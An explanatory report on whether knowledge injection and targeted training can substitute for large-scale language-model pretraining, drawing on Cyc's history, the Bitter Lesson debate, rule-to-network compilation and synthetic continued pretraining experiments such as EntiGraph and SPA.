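# Knowledge injection and targeted training as alternatives to large-scale pretraining

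## What do pretraining, knowledge injection and targeted training mean?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers choose a general design, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). Instead of developers writing the model's abilities by hand, an automatic procedure adjusts these numbers until the output improves. Today's strong models go through several rounds of this adjustment. The first and broadest round, pretraining, uses trillions of words of varied text and a great deal of hardware. The later rounds usually use far less text, which developers choose with particular abilities in mind.

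A developer might be able to build a model more cheaply by giving it the specialised knowledge it needs, training it for the tasks that matter, and skipping most of the pretraining. People at the leading laboratories have taken positions on whether this would work, or whether these methods only help a model that has already had large-scale pretraining. The answer depends a good deal on what "pretraining", "knowledge injection" and "targeted training" mean.

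### Predicting the next token

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text, a task it repeats an enormous number of times. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The web page collection prepared for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) held 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about seven tokens for every five words.

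*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates pretraining with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, "chocolate". If that probability was 5%, the penalty is about 3.0. At 50% it is about 0.7, and at 100% it is zero. The average penalty over a long text is the loss, or log-perplexity. Parameters start out random, and a model that gave equal probability to 150,000 possible tokens would have a loss near 12. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made that text more probable. Developers then measure the loss on text kept out of training to check whether the model has learned anything general, and "pretraining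 loss" usually refers to this figure.

Predicting text well amounts to compressing it well, because a token to which the model assigns a high probability takes few bits to store. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) tested this on news articles published a year after the release of the open model Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter version compressed the text to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 2.47 for the ordinary compression program zstd. The comparison favours the model because it leaves out the model's parameters, which take up thousands of times more space than the articles. The articles were too recent to be in the training data, so the model could not have memorised them. It must have learned regularities of English and of the world that news describes.

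### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard language model, it is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

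In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model in its Olmo 3 family on 5.5 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and the rule then counts only the active ones. Beam, described in the company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion are active at a time. Pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times as many as Olmo.

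### The stages of building a model

**Pretraining** produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is awkward to use because it treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given a request for a poem about rain, it may well continue with a second homework question instead of writing the poem. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 took about 44 days, first on 512 chips and then on 1,024.

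**Continued pretraining** uses the same training task on documents from a chosen field. A bank or a hospital can do this to another developer's base model. When the original developer does it before a release, it is usually called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining as a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, on more specialised data with some general text mixed in. The general text is included because midtraining should improve chosen abilities, such as mathematics and coding, without the model losing its general ones (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, 2025). Olmo's midtraining covered 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining count. The team ran it twice in parallel and merged the results, all within about a day and a half. They then trained the model on a further 100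 billion tokens so that it could handle long documents.

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on worked examples instead of documents. Each example pairs a request with a good response, which the model learns to imitate. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as mainly drawing out and formatting capability the model already has, rather than adding more. That description fits training on short instructions reasonably well, but it fits Olmo 3 less well, because Olmo 3's examples include long step-by-step reasoning written by other models, from which a model could plausibly learn methods as well as a style of response. Many developers add a round of preference tuning, which trains the model to favour whichever of two answers a judge prefers.

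**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own repeated attempts at a task instead of giving it responses to copy. The attempts are scored, and training makes the successful ones more probable. With verifiable rewards, a program scores them automatically by running the code or checking the final number. One practical advantage, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), is that when every task has an unambiguous check, the developer need not train a second model to judge answers and so avoids that model's errors. Reinforcement learning also takes more compute per token than pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts roughly ten operations per parameter per token instead of six, because the model must generate each attempt and a reference copy must evaluate it before the ordinary training step.

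Opinions differ on how much this last stage can create. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", because it cannot reward an attempt the model never makes. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a long run changes which attempts the model makes, so a skill that was out of reach in the first week may be within reach by the fourth. Reflection's team pretrained Beam in just under four weeks on 6,144 chips and later ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 chips of the same type, so reinforcement learning used more chip time. The team saw no plateau and reports that skills such as web browsing and breaking problems into parts developed "organically". But reinforcement learning may not be the only source of those skills. Beam's midtraining had already included material on software engineering and using the command line, and the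 model was fine-tuned on worked examples before the reinforcement learning run.

### Where injection and targeting fit

Knowledge injection means giving a model information it lacks. *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as adding "external or embedded domain expertise". Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer questions about the dosing rules for a new drug. It can embed the rules in the model's parameters by training it further on the drug's documentation. Or it can keep the rules external through retrieval, which leaves the parameters unchanged and uses a search system to find the relevant page for each question and add it to the model's input. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) treats both methods as knowledge injection and compares them.

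Targeted training prepares a model for particular tasks or fields. It may use worked examples, rewards, or a narrow body of text, and it may start from a pretrained model or from random parameters. It overlaps with knowledge injection because a chemistry textbook, for example, both contains facts and shows how to solve problems.

The stages also don't divide cleanly into broad and targeted. Beam's pretraining data was already heavily selected: about 35% of the mixture was code and another 24% was science and technical material, and the model went through both more than twice on average. Olmo's midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and reasoning examples like those used in fine-tuning. So when somebody reports that a model did well "without much pretraining", how much text it processed in total and how varied that text was matter much more than what the stage was called.

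### Facts, skills and the ability to learn

Knowing a fact, having a skill and being able to learn a new skill are different properties, but people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Results from Ettinger and colleagues show that a model can become much better at mathematics while recalling fewer facts. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, both with 32 billion parameters, the score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 4.6 to 80.6. The score on PopQA, which tests recall of facts about people, places and works, fell from 37.2 to 30.9. The two models differ in both pretraining and later training, so we cannot tell from this comparison which stage caused the changes.

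Neither score measures the ability to learn. To measure that, one could give both models the same small number of examples of a task outside their training and compare how much each improves. Researchers use "data efficiency" to describe how much data a learner needs, and "transfer" to describe improvement on tasks that training did not cover. A model could pass every existing mathematics test and still need a million examples to learn an unfamiliar board game, while a model that cannot name a minor novelist's birthplace may learn quickly. Injection experiments mostly concern facts and reinforcement learning experiments mostly concern skills, but much of the interest in either comes from people who want to know about learning in general.

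### Two claims and what would count for them

The strong claim is that knowledge injection and targeted training can replace large-scale pretraining, and the weak claim is that they add much to a model that has already been pretrained at large scale.

Good evidence for the strong claim would be a model that starts from random parameters, trains on a modest amount of selected data and task rewards, and then matches the large pretrained models of its day across a wide range of work, including work it wasn't trained for. Success in one narrow domain wouldn't be enough, because programs with no pretraining can already play superb chess.

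How compute is counted matters just as much, because a model can benefit from pretraining that its own compute figure leaves out. It may start from someone else's base model, learn from text written by a large pretrained model (synthetic data), or imitate such a model's outputs directly (distillation). *Limite 1B* (2026) openly acknowledges the problem in its comparison chart, which counts a single training stage for one rival, VibeThinker 3B, and only a trillion tokens of midtraining for another, MiniCPM5 2B, leaving out the earlier pretraining. Limite's own figure includes distillation, but the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, applied to the student, omits the teacher's compute. Such results can still be impressive engineering, but they are not evidence that pretraining is dispensable, because they depend on pretraining done earlier.

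The weak claim needs only a before-and-after comparison on one base model. That comparison can mislead if the test questions were already in the pretraining data, because later training may simply help the model recall the answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which such leakage made spurious rewards as effective as true ones. To avoid this, they released versions of Olmo 3 that go straight from base model to reinforcement learning, on tasks they had checked against the earlier training data.

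No amount of evidence for the weak claim supports the strong claim. Evidence against the strong claim would be that the same targeted training produces smaller and smaller gains as the amount of prior pretraining decreases. An intermediate claim could also be true, since targeted training might let a developer use a tenth of the usual pretraining but not eliminate it.

Forecasters who accept the strong claim should expect small, specialised projects to produce capable systems, and that progress would not show up in chip purchases or pretraining loss. Those who reject it can watch the few organisations that can afford very large pretraining runs, and treat later training stages as multiplying the capabilities those runs produce.

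### The case that pretraining does the work

The clearest recent statement against the strong claim comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) concedes that modern AI may look from a distance like a collection of techniques for particular capabilities, but argues that those techniques are mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process". That process is training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large corpus. The statement accompanied loss figures for 13 OpenAI base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss in these figures has fallen much faster since early 2026.

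This is compatible with the weak claim, since an ability can be harnessed well or badly. It is a claim about where the ability originates, and loss figures alone cannot establish it. These figures show that base models become better predictors, but they don't measure what later training adds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling paper, makes this limitation explicit in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. That stage "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, which is a larger role than harnessing. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objecting that a measure of pretraining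 misses "at least half the picture". Even so, Mowshowitz is discussing how much later stages add to a large pretraining run and does not suggest doing without one.

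## What happened when researchers tried to write the knowledge down by hand?

Pachocki, Kaplan and Mowshowitz all have in mind models that have already learned from an enormous amount of text. For several decades, much of AI research tried to do without that stage by asking specialists what they knew and typing it in, rule by rule. This is the most direct form of knowledge injection, and its record is one of the few long-running tests of the strong claim, or at least of a hand-written version of it.

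### Expert systems

An expert system combines facts about the case at hand with if-then rules, most of which come from interviews with specialists. A general program called an inference engine works out what follows. A toy system for skin complaints might have these rules:

1. If there are red spots on the body, then there is a rash.
2. If there is a rash and no vaccination, then suspect measles.
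3. If there is a suspicion of measles, then order a blood test.

A nurse enters two facts, red spots and no vaccination. In forward chaining, the engine looks for a rule whose conditions hold, finds rule 1, and adds "rash" to the facts. Rule 2 now applies, and then rule 3. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a possible conclusion, such as measles, and looks for facts that would establish it. R1, which the computer maker DEC used from 1981, chained forward, and the medical program Mycin chained backward.

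Both engines were simple, and the programs' performance came mostly from their rules. Given the formula C20H43N, the chemistry program Dendral had to find the arrangement of atoms that fitted some laboratory measurements. Geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut that to about 14.7 million, rules for reading mass spectra and general chemistry cut it to about 1.1 million, and rules for nuclear magnetic resonance, another type of measurement, left one.

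Those figures come from *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987), which also describes how such systems failed. In one example, a skin disease program might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. The toy system would do the same, since a rusty car has red spots and has not been vaccinated. No specialist would think to mention that the patient must be alive. A programmer can add a rule about cars, but the program could still misdiagnose dolls and portraits. Connecting many expert systems did not solve the problem either, because each one simplified the world differently to suit its own task.

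### The argument for a large stock of knowledge

Edward Feigenbaum had helped to build Dendral. Douglas Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that searched for new rules of thumb and, with a lot of help from Lenat, won a war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982. Eurisko repeatedly stopped making discoveries, and Lenat came to believe that it had too little knowledge.

Their central claim, the Knowledge Principle, is that a program performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply to the task. They thought 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many narrow tasks. The Breadth Hypothesis adds that a program also needs layers of more general knowledge to fall back on in unexpected situations, as people do. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit, for example, turns to general electronics, then to common sense about machines (turn it off and on, or hit it),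 then to analogies with quite different things.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued that learning depends on what the learner already knows, so a program that starts with little learns slowly. They concluded that people would have to enter the first large stock of knowledge by hand. After that, the program could learn faster by reading, and once it reached the edge of human knowledge, it would do its own research. They estimated that the initial stock would contain under a million "frames", or concepts, and that building it would take a decade, about two person-centuries of work and $50 million. One of the estimates behind the figure of a million came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who assumed that people store about four new items in long-term memory per hour from birth to adulthood.

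The evidence for the Knowledge Principle was good, at least for narrow tasks. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted they had less for the Breadth Hypothesis, and less still for their plan. AI could need broad knowledge without people having to type it in. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, wholeheartedly agrees that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, and then asks how to encode it. Pretraining is another way to do that. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes they thought would not come true, but their case for breadth now reads like an argument for pretraining on varied text before training for any one job.

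### Cyc

Lenat started the project, Cyc, in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas, and from 1995 he ran it as a company, Cycorp. The team began with encyclopedia articles but soon saw that these were the wrong thing to encode, because the program lacked the knowledge that the articles' writers assumed readers already had. For example, people must be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995).

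Staff, many of them philosophers, wrote each such item as an assertion in a formal language. This was slow because ordinary sentences leave much of their structure unstated. To record that John gave Mary a book, they created an object for the event and attached separate assertions for the giver, the receiver and the book, so that someone could add the date or place later. They also had to state the context in which each assertion held, since "Socrates is alive" is true only in some years. Cyc's developers once estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including testing.

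The estimate of how many rules Cyc needed kept rising. In an interview in WIRED's *CYC-O*, Lenat accepted that it had gone from one million to two million and then four, explaining that "we drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are". He added that another 20 to 40 million items would have to follow. The date at which Cyc would start to learn by reading also moved.

| Year of forecast | What Lenat expected | What happened |
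|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A decade of hand entry, then a decade of learning from language, ending with human-level breadth and depth | In 2023 staff still checked each axiom by hand |
| 1991 | Reading overtakes hand entry in 1994 or 1995, at about 10 million facts | Cyc had about 1 million assertions in 1995 |
| 1995 | Cyc begins to learn by itself within ten years | In 2006 a system for turning English into Cyc's logic was right about half the time |
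| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and everything humanity collectively knows by about 2011 | Cyc had about 15 million assertions in 2015 |

In 2016 Lenat spoke of Cyc's "doneness" in MIT Technology Review (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*), and a new company set out to sell it to hospitals and banks. Yuxi Liu, the project's historian, went through its archives and concluded that it had failed. By Liu's count, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Cyc had reached about 30 million assertions after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, four times the money and ten times the labour estimated in 1987. By 2017 it also held about 1.5 million concepts, more than the million that were supposed to cover everything people know. Cyc's developers built the stock of knowledge late, and the promised acceleration still did not come.

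Several facts complicate this verdict. Cycorp relied on contracts, and Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of its funding moved the project in the direction it needed to go. Some of the knowledge was reusable. Lenat claimed that about 95% of the assertions used in a Cleveland Clinic system for answering questions about heart surgery were already in Cyc. He also never treated success as certain, and in the profile *Doug Lenat* he gave the project a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works. Cycorp published so little that outsiders could not measure how much common sense the system had, which makes it hard to say exactly where it fell short.

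Still, Cyc's main obstacle was fairly clearly that it needed common sense to read English and needed to read English to get enough common sense. Even the clinic's staff had to build their queries by choosing among fragments in Cyc's own language. Reasoning was also a problem. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected a simple, standard engine to be enough, but Cyc ended up with more than 1,000 specialised ones, and its developers switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it. In his last years Lenat argued for joining Cyc to large language models, as Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* recounts. By then those models, whose knowledge had not been written down by hand, were often better than Cyc at interpreting English.

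### The bitter lesson

Cyc fits a pattern that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), although he doesn't mention Cyc. Sutton argues that building researchers' own knowledge into a program helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a general method using much more computation eventually wins. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while the amount a researcher can type in a year stays about the same. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the two general methods he names are search and learning.

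Go is the strongest of Sutton's four examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Chess is a weaker example. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on enormous search, but it judged positions using thousands of features that its designers had chosen, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Sutton also selected these four cases and doesn't count the general methods that used a lot of computation and failed.

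The reference article *Bitter lesson* describes a study of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found "strong adherence" to Sutton's principles. This shows which methods researchers came to favour, but not whether they were right to favour them. A second study in the article is more useful because it compared methods directly. It found that in reinforcement learning, general techniques for stabilising training did significantly better than improvements specific to the field.

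The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people still supply knowledge, but at different stages. They design the network, decide how to train it, and collect and label the examples. Brooks thinks that labelling millions of images is as much "building knowledge in" as writing a module to handle colour. Brooks's leading example is the convolutional network, whose designers built in the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks says that having a network learn this would make training many times more expensive.

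A 2020 experiment by Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google partly counters that example. They trained image models without most of this built-in structure. The models did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. So the built-in knowledge substituted for data, and it mattered much less when data was plentiful. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) similarly argues that structure helps a program learn from fewer samples when data and computation are not free. It also reports the researcher Csaba Szepesvári's view that the real bitter lesson is that nobody can predict what will work.

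Brooks's broader point has held up better. AI companies now pay specialists to write tests and worked examples. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the head of one firm that recruits them explained why it had advertised for poets at $150 an hour. Even AlphaGo Zero needed people to supply the rules of Go and the definition of a win.

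Sutton's argument is therefore a good one against writing knowledge down by hand, but it doesn't count against targeted training, because reinforcement learning on chosen tasks also turns computation into skill. If anything, the argument is in some tension with pretraining. Sutton wants agents that can discover things, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the written record contains much of what people have discovered.

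### Content or method: Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the same question on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, as part of a longer argument about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be. Hanson thought intelligence was mostly accumulated content: a great many facts, tools and small tricks. In a post called "I Heart CYC", he praised Lenat's project and dismissed as fantasy the idea of getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how to think mattered most. He admired Eurisko but considered Cyc a waste of Lenat's time.

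Much of the disagreement came from how each interpreted human history. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains are fairly similar to those of chimpanzees, and that evolution made the change quickly, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. That looks like a small improvement in method with enormous effects. Hanson replied that humans gained the ability to share and accumulate culture, which is content rather than method.

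They made different predictions based on this. Yudkowsky thought a single project could find the missing insights, after which its AI might improve itself and very quickly leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected many organisations to contribute and trade pieces, so progress would spread widely and no small team would overtake the world.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected anything quite like a large language model. Feeding raw text into one fairly simple design worked, which counts against Hanson. But it took trillions of tokens of human writing, and several well-funded companies reached similar results, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. The choice between content and method left out the possibility of a general method whose main use is to absorb content. The success of pretraining does not settle whether AI can improve itself as fast as Yudkowsky expected.

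### Compiling rules into a network

Hand-written knowledge does not have to stay outside a neural network. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's KBANN, which they described in full in 1994, turns rules into weights. Take rule 2 of the toy system, "if there is a rash and no vaccination, then suspect measles". KBANN creates a unit for the conclusion and connects it to each condition, with a weight of +4 for a condition that must hold and −4 for one that must not. It then subtracts a threshold of 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must hold. Here P is 1, so the threshold is 2. The unit computes

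total = 4 × rash − 4 × vaccinated − 2

and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1 using the function 1/(1 + e^−total).

| Rash | Vaccinated | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.002 |

The output is high only when the rule applies, so the network starts with the rule in its weights. KBANN then adds weak connections to other inputs and trains the network on examples, which can correct the rule or add conditions that the specialist forgot. Towell and Shavlik tried this on 106 short stretches of bacterial DNA, half of which were promoters, the places where a cell begins to read a gene. The biologists' rules alone did no better than chance. A network trained from random weights made 8 errors, and one that started from the rules made 4. The test is tiny, but it suggests that even poor rules can give training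 a useful start.

David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind did something similar for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their compiler, Tracr (2023), turns a short program into transformer weights that carry it out, without any training. One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, one layer marks each token 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention step averages the marks up to each position. For the input x, a, c, x it gives 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. The team built Tracr to give researchers models with known workings for testing tools that inspect networks, not as a way to build capable models. A later compiler, ALTA (Shaw and colleagues, 2024), can handle loops, and its developers used it to study algorithms that a transformer can represent but does not learn through ordinary training.

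As in that last use, compilation can put a skill into the weights when training would miss it, but somebody has to write the program first. Rule 1 of the toy system looks complete only because a nurse has already looked at the patient and decided there are red spots. Doctors can recognise a measles rash in a photograph, but nobody has been able to write down rules that take the colours of a million pixels and reliably give the same answer. Most of what makes language models useful, such as following a loosely worded request or noticing a gap in an argument, is similarly hard to write down as rules. When people can specify a skill completely, as with sorting a list, they usually have little reason to compile it into a network, because an ordinary program will do the job and a model can run it.

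## What does it take to put new facts into a trained model?

Continued pretraining on a small set of documents works surprisingly badly as a way to teach a language model new facts, even though it is the obvious method. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model with 8 billion parameters, on 265 articles and short books. After four passes through the text, the model answered fewer questions about it correctly than before the training.

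### Memorising a sentence without learning the fact

Real documents make this hard to study, because nobody knows which facts a model already learned in pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by writing six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They trained a small model with 124 million parameters from scratch, only on these biographies, until it could complete the sentences almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

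After 540 passes through the second group's biographies, the model correctly answered 9.7% of the questions about them. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name in the biographies. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the model partway through a biography and trained a simple classifier to predict the person's employer from the model's internal state. The classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. So the model had linked the employer to the facts that preceded it in the text rather than to the person. It had learned something like "whoever was born on this date and studied communications at this university works at Meta", and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't include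 those facts.

Five biographies per person, each with different wording and a different sentence order, raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%. The classifier could now identify all six facts as soon as the name appeared. Order seems to have mattered more than wording. Five reworded versions in a fixed order raised accuracy to only 41%, while five shuffled versions of the same six sentences raised it to 70%. This makes sense, because when the employer comes first, the model has only the name to predict it from.

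When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with one biography per person. When they gave only some people several biographies, accuracy also rose for those who had just one. The web data used to pretrain real models describes thousands of famous people in many ways, so these models probably store new facts better than a model trained on only one biography per person. The experiment therefore overstates the difficulty somewhat, although Llama 3 had the same advantage and still learned very little from the raw articles.

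### How many repetitions, and how much fits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can hold. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, and a birth city chosen from 200 takes about 7.6. The university, subject and employer add another 23, and the city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. A whole biography therefore contains about 47 bits, plus a few for the name.

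They then trained models of many sizes on up to 20 million invented people. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times, in whatever wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, the 124-million-parameter model could store the facts about four to five million people. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks contain. The figure hardly depended on the model's design, and rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not lower it.

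Estimates vary somewhat with the method. Morris and colleagues, who tried to separate memorised text from general patterns, later estimated about 3.6 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites their figure and takes 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

Llama 3 failed to learn the 265 articles because it had too few exposures to them, with too little variety. It clearly had enough space. The articles come to 1.3 million tokens, and with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, even completely random text of that length would hold at most 22 million bits. That is about 0.14% of the 16 billion bits that the model's 8 billion parameters could store. Pretraining may already have filled much of that space, but making room for another 0.14% should not be hard.

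The rest of the training mixture also matters. Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one. With 100 exposures per useful fact, the model stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the useless text. With 1,000 exposures, it stored only 1.3 times less. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address could mark Wikipedia pages, cut the 20-fold loss to twofold. The model learned to prioritize marked text without explicit instruction.

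### Synthetic continued pretraining

Popular facts get their thousand varied exposures from the web for free. The dosing rules in a hospital's new drug manual may appear once. Yang and colleagues' solution is to have a language model write the missing variety, using a procedure they call EntiGraph:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its main entities, meaning people, places, things and concepts. For the drug manual, these might include the drug, kidney function and a common blood thinner.
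2. The procedure picks two or three entities from the list. The language model receives them with the document and writes a passage about how they relate, such as how poor kidney function changes the dose for someone who also takes the blood thinner.
3. After many such combinations, the developer continues pretraining the target model on all the passages, with some general web text mixed in so that it forgets less of what it knew.

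The second step is meant to make the passages more varied. A model told only to paraphrase a manual tends to produce similar paraphrases, but a list of 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, each of which requires a different passage.

Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to turn their 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. They tested Llama 3 8B on 4,609 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark on which guessing would score 25%. Each question included the article's name but not its text.

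| Model | Help at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | None | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | Retrieval | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 | The whole article | 86.1% |

Training raised Llama 3's score by 16.7 percentage points and retrieval raised it by 20.9, so training produced about 80% as much improvement. That is a good result, but retrieval was a fairly weak baseline here, because Llama 3 still missed about four in ten questions even though the search system found the right article 99.6% of the time. GPT-4's score suggests that a stronger model would have gained far more from the same text.

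The knowledge also appeared in answers outside the quiz. After the team trained the model to follow instructions, they asked it how dentistry in the United States had changed. It mentioned the growth of cosmetic dentistry, which one of the articles discusses, although the question did not name the article.

Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Accuracy rose more slowly with plain paraphrasing, which the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

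EntiGraph adds no facts that were not already in the articles, so it may seem odd that it helps so much. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model. Suppose an article links A to B in one place and B to C in another. In their model, training on the article teaches those two links but not the link from A to C. A generated passage about A and C states the missing link outright. If each new passage has a chance *q* of covering a particular link, the chance that the target model has learned it after *t* passages is

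1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*

If each passage has a 1% chance (*q*) of stating a link, the link has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 passages. When *q* is 0.01%, that chance falls to 1%, and reaching 63% takes 10,000 passages. Averaging over links with different values of *q* gives a curve that rises quickly, slows, and then flattens once the model has learned everything that follows from the text. The formula fits the measured accuracies well, but it has several adjustable parameters and the data stop before the flat part. It also treats learning as pure memorisation, so it doesn't address whether real models can combine injected facts without passages that state the links.

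### Did the stronger model do the teaching?

GPT-4 Turbo was a much stronger model than Llama 3 8B, so its passages might have taught Llama 3 better reasoning or extra background rather than the contents of the articles. However, the table shows that the trained Llama 3 beat GPT-4 when neither had the text, which counts against this explanation. In *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) ran a better test by repeating the experiment with passages written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as strong as the model being trained. Accuracy was lower at every dataset size, but it rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens it also passed GPT-4's score. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the articles, with a better writer adding a fixed amount of accuracy.

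Yang's group also checked 150 of GPT-4 Turbo's sentences by hand. About half were opinion or interpretation, and the articles supported 94% of the rest. That is reassuring for short stories and journalism, but the sample of factual sentences was only about 70, and a hospital could not accept one unsupported statement about doses in every 18. According to the thesis, errors may be more common with harder material such as research papers.

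These experiments support only the weak claim, because the model that learned from the passages and the models that wrote them, including the weaker one, had all been through large-scale pretraining.

### Simple prompts at a large scale

Methods developed after EntiGraph write the training text in more elaborate ways. Active Reading asks a model to invent study strategies for each document and then applies them. SEAL uses reinforcement learning to train a generator that writes the text. The target model trains on that text, and the generator's reward is the target model's score on questions about the document.

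In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether any of this was necessary. They wrote seven fixed prompts based on research into how people study. With these prompts, a model generates key concepts, a mind map, implications, hard questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. It applies each prompt to each document repeatedly, and the target model trains on the results. They compared methods using the same number of training tokens.

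| Test | Before training | Earlier methods | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (paragraphs from Wikipedia) | 31.3% | SEAL 74.2%, Active Reading 90.3% | 91.3% |
| QuALITY (long articles) | 39.3% | Active Reading 51.8%, EntiGraph 56.2% | 57.0% |
| MultiHop-RAG (questions that need several articles), Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | EntiGraph 84.3%, Active Reading 84.4% | 88.4% |

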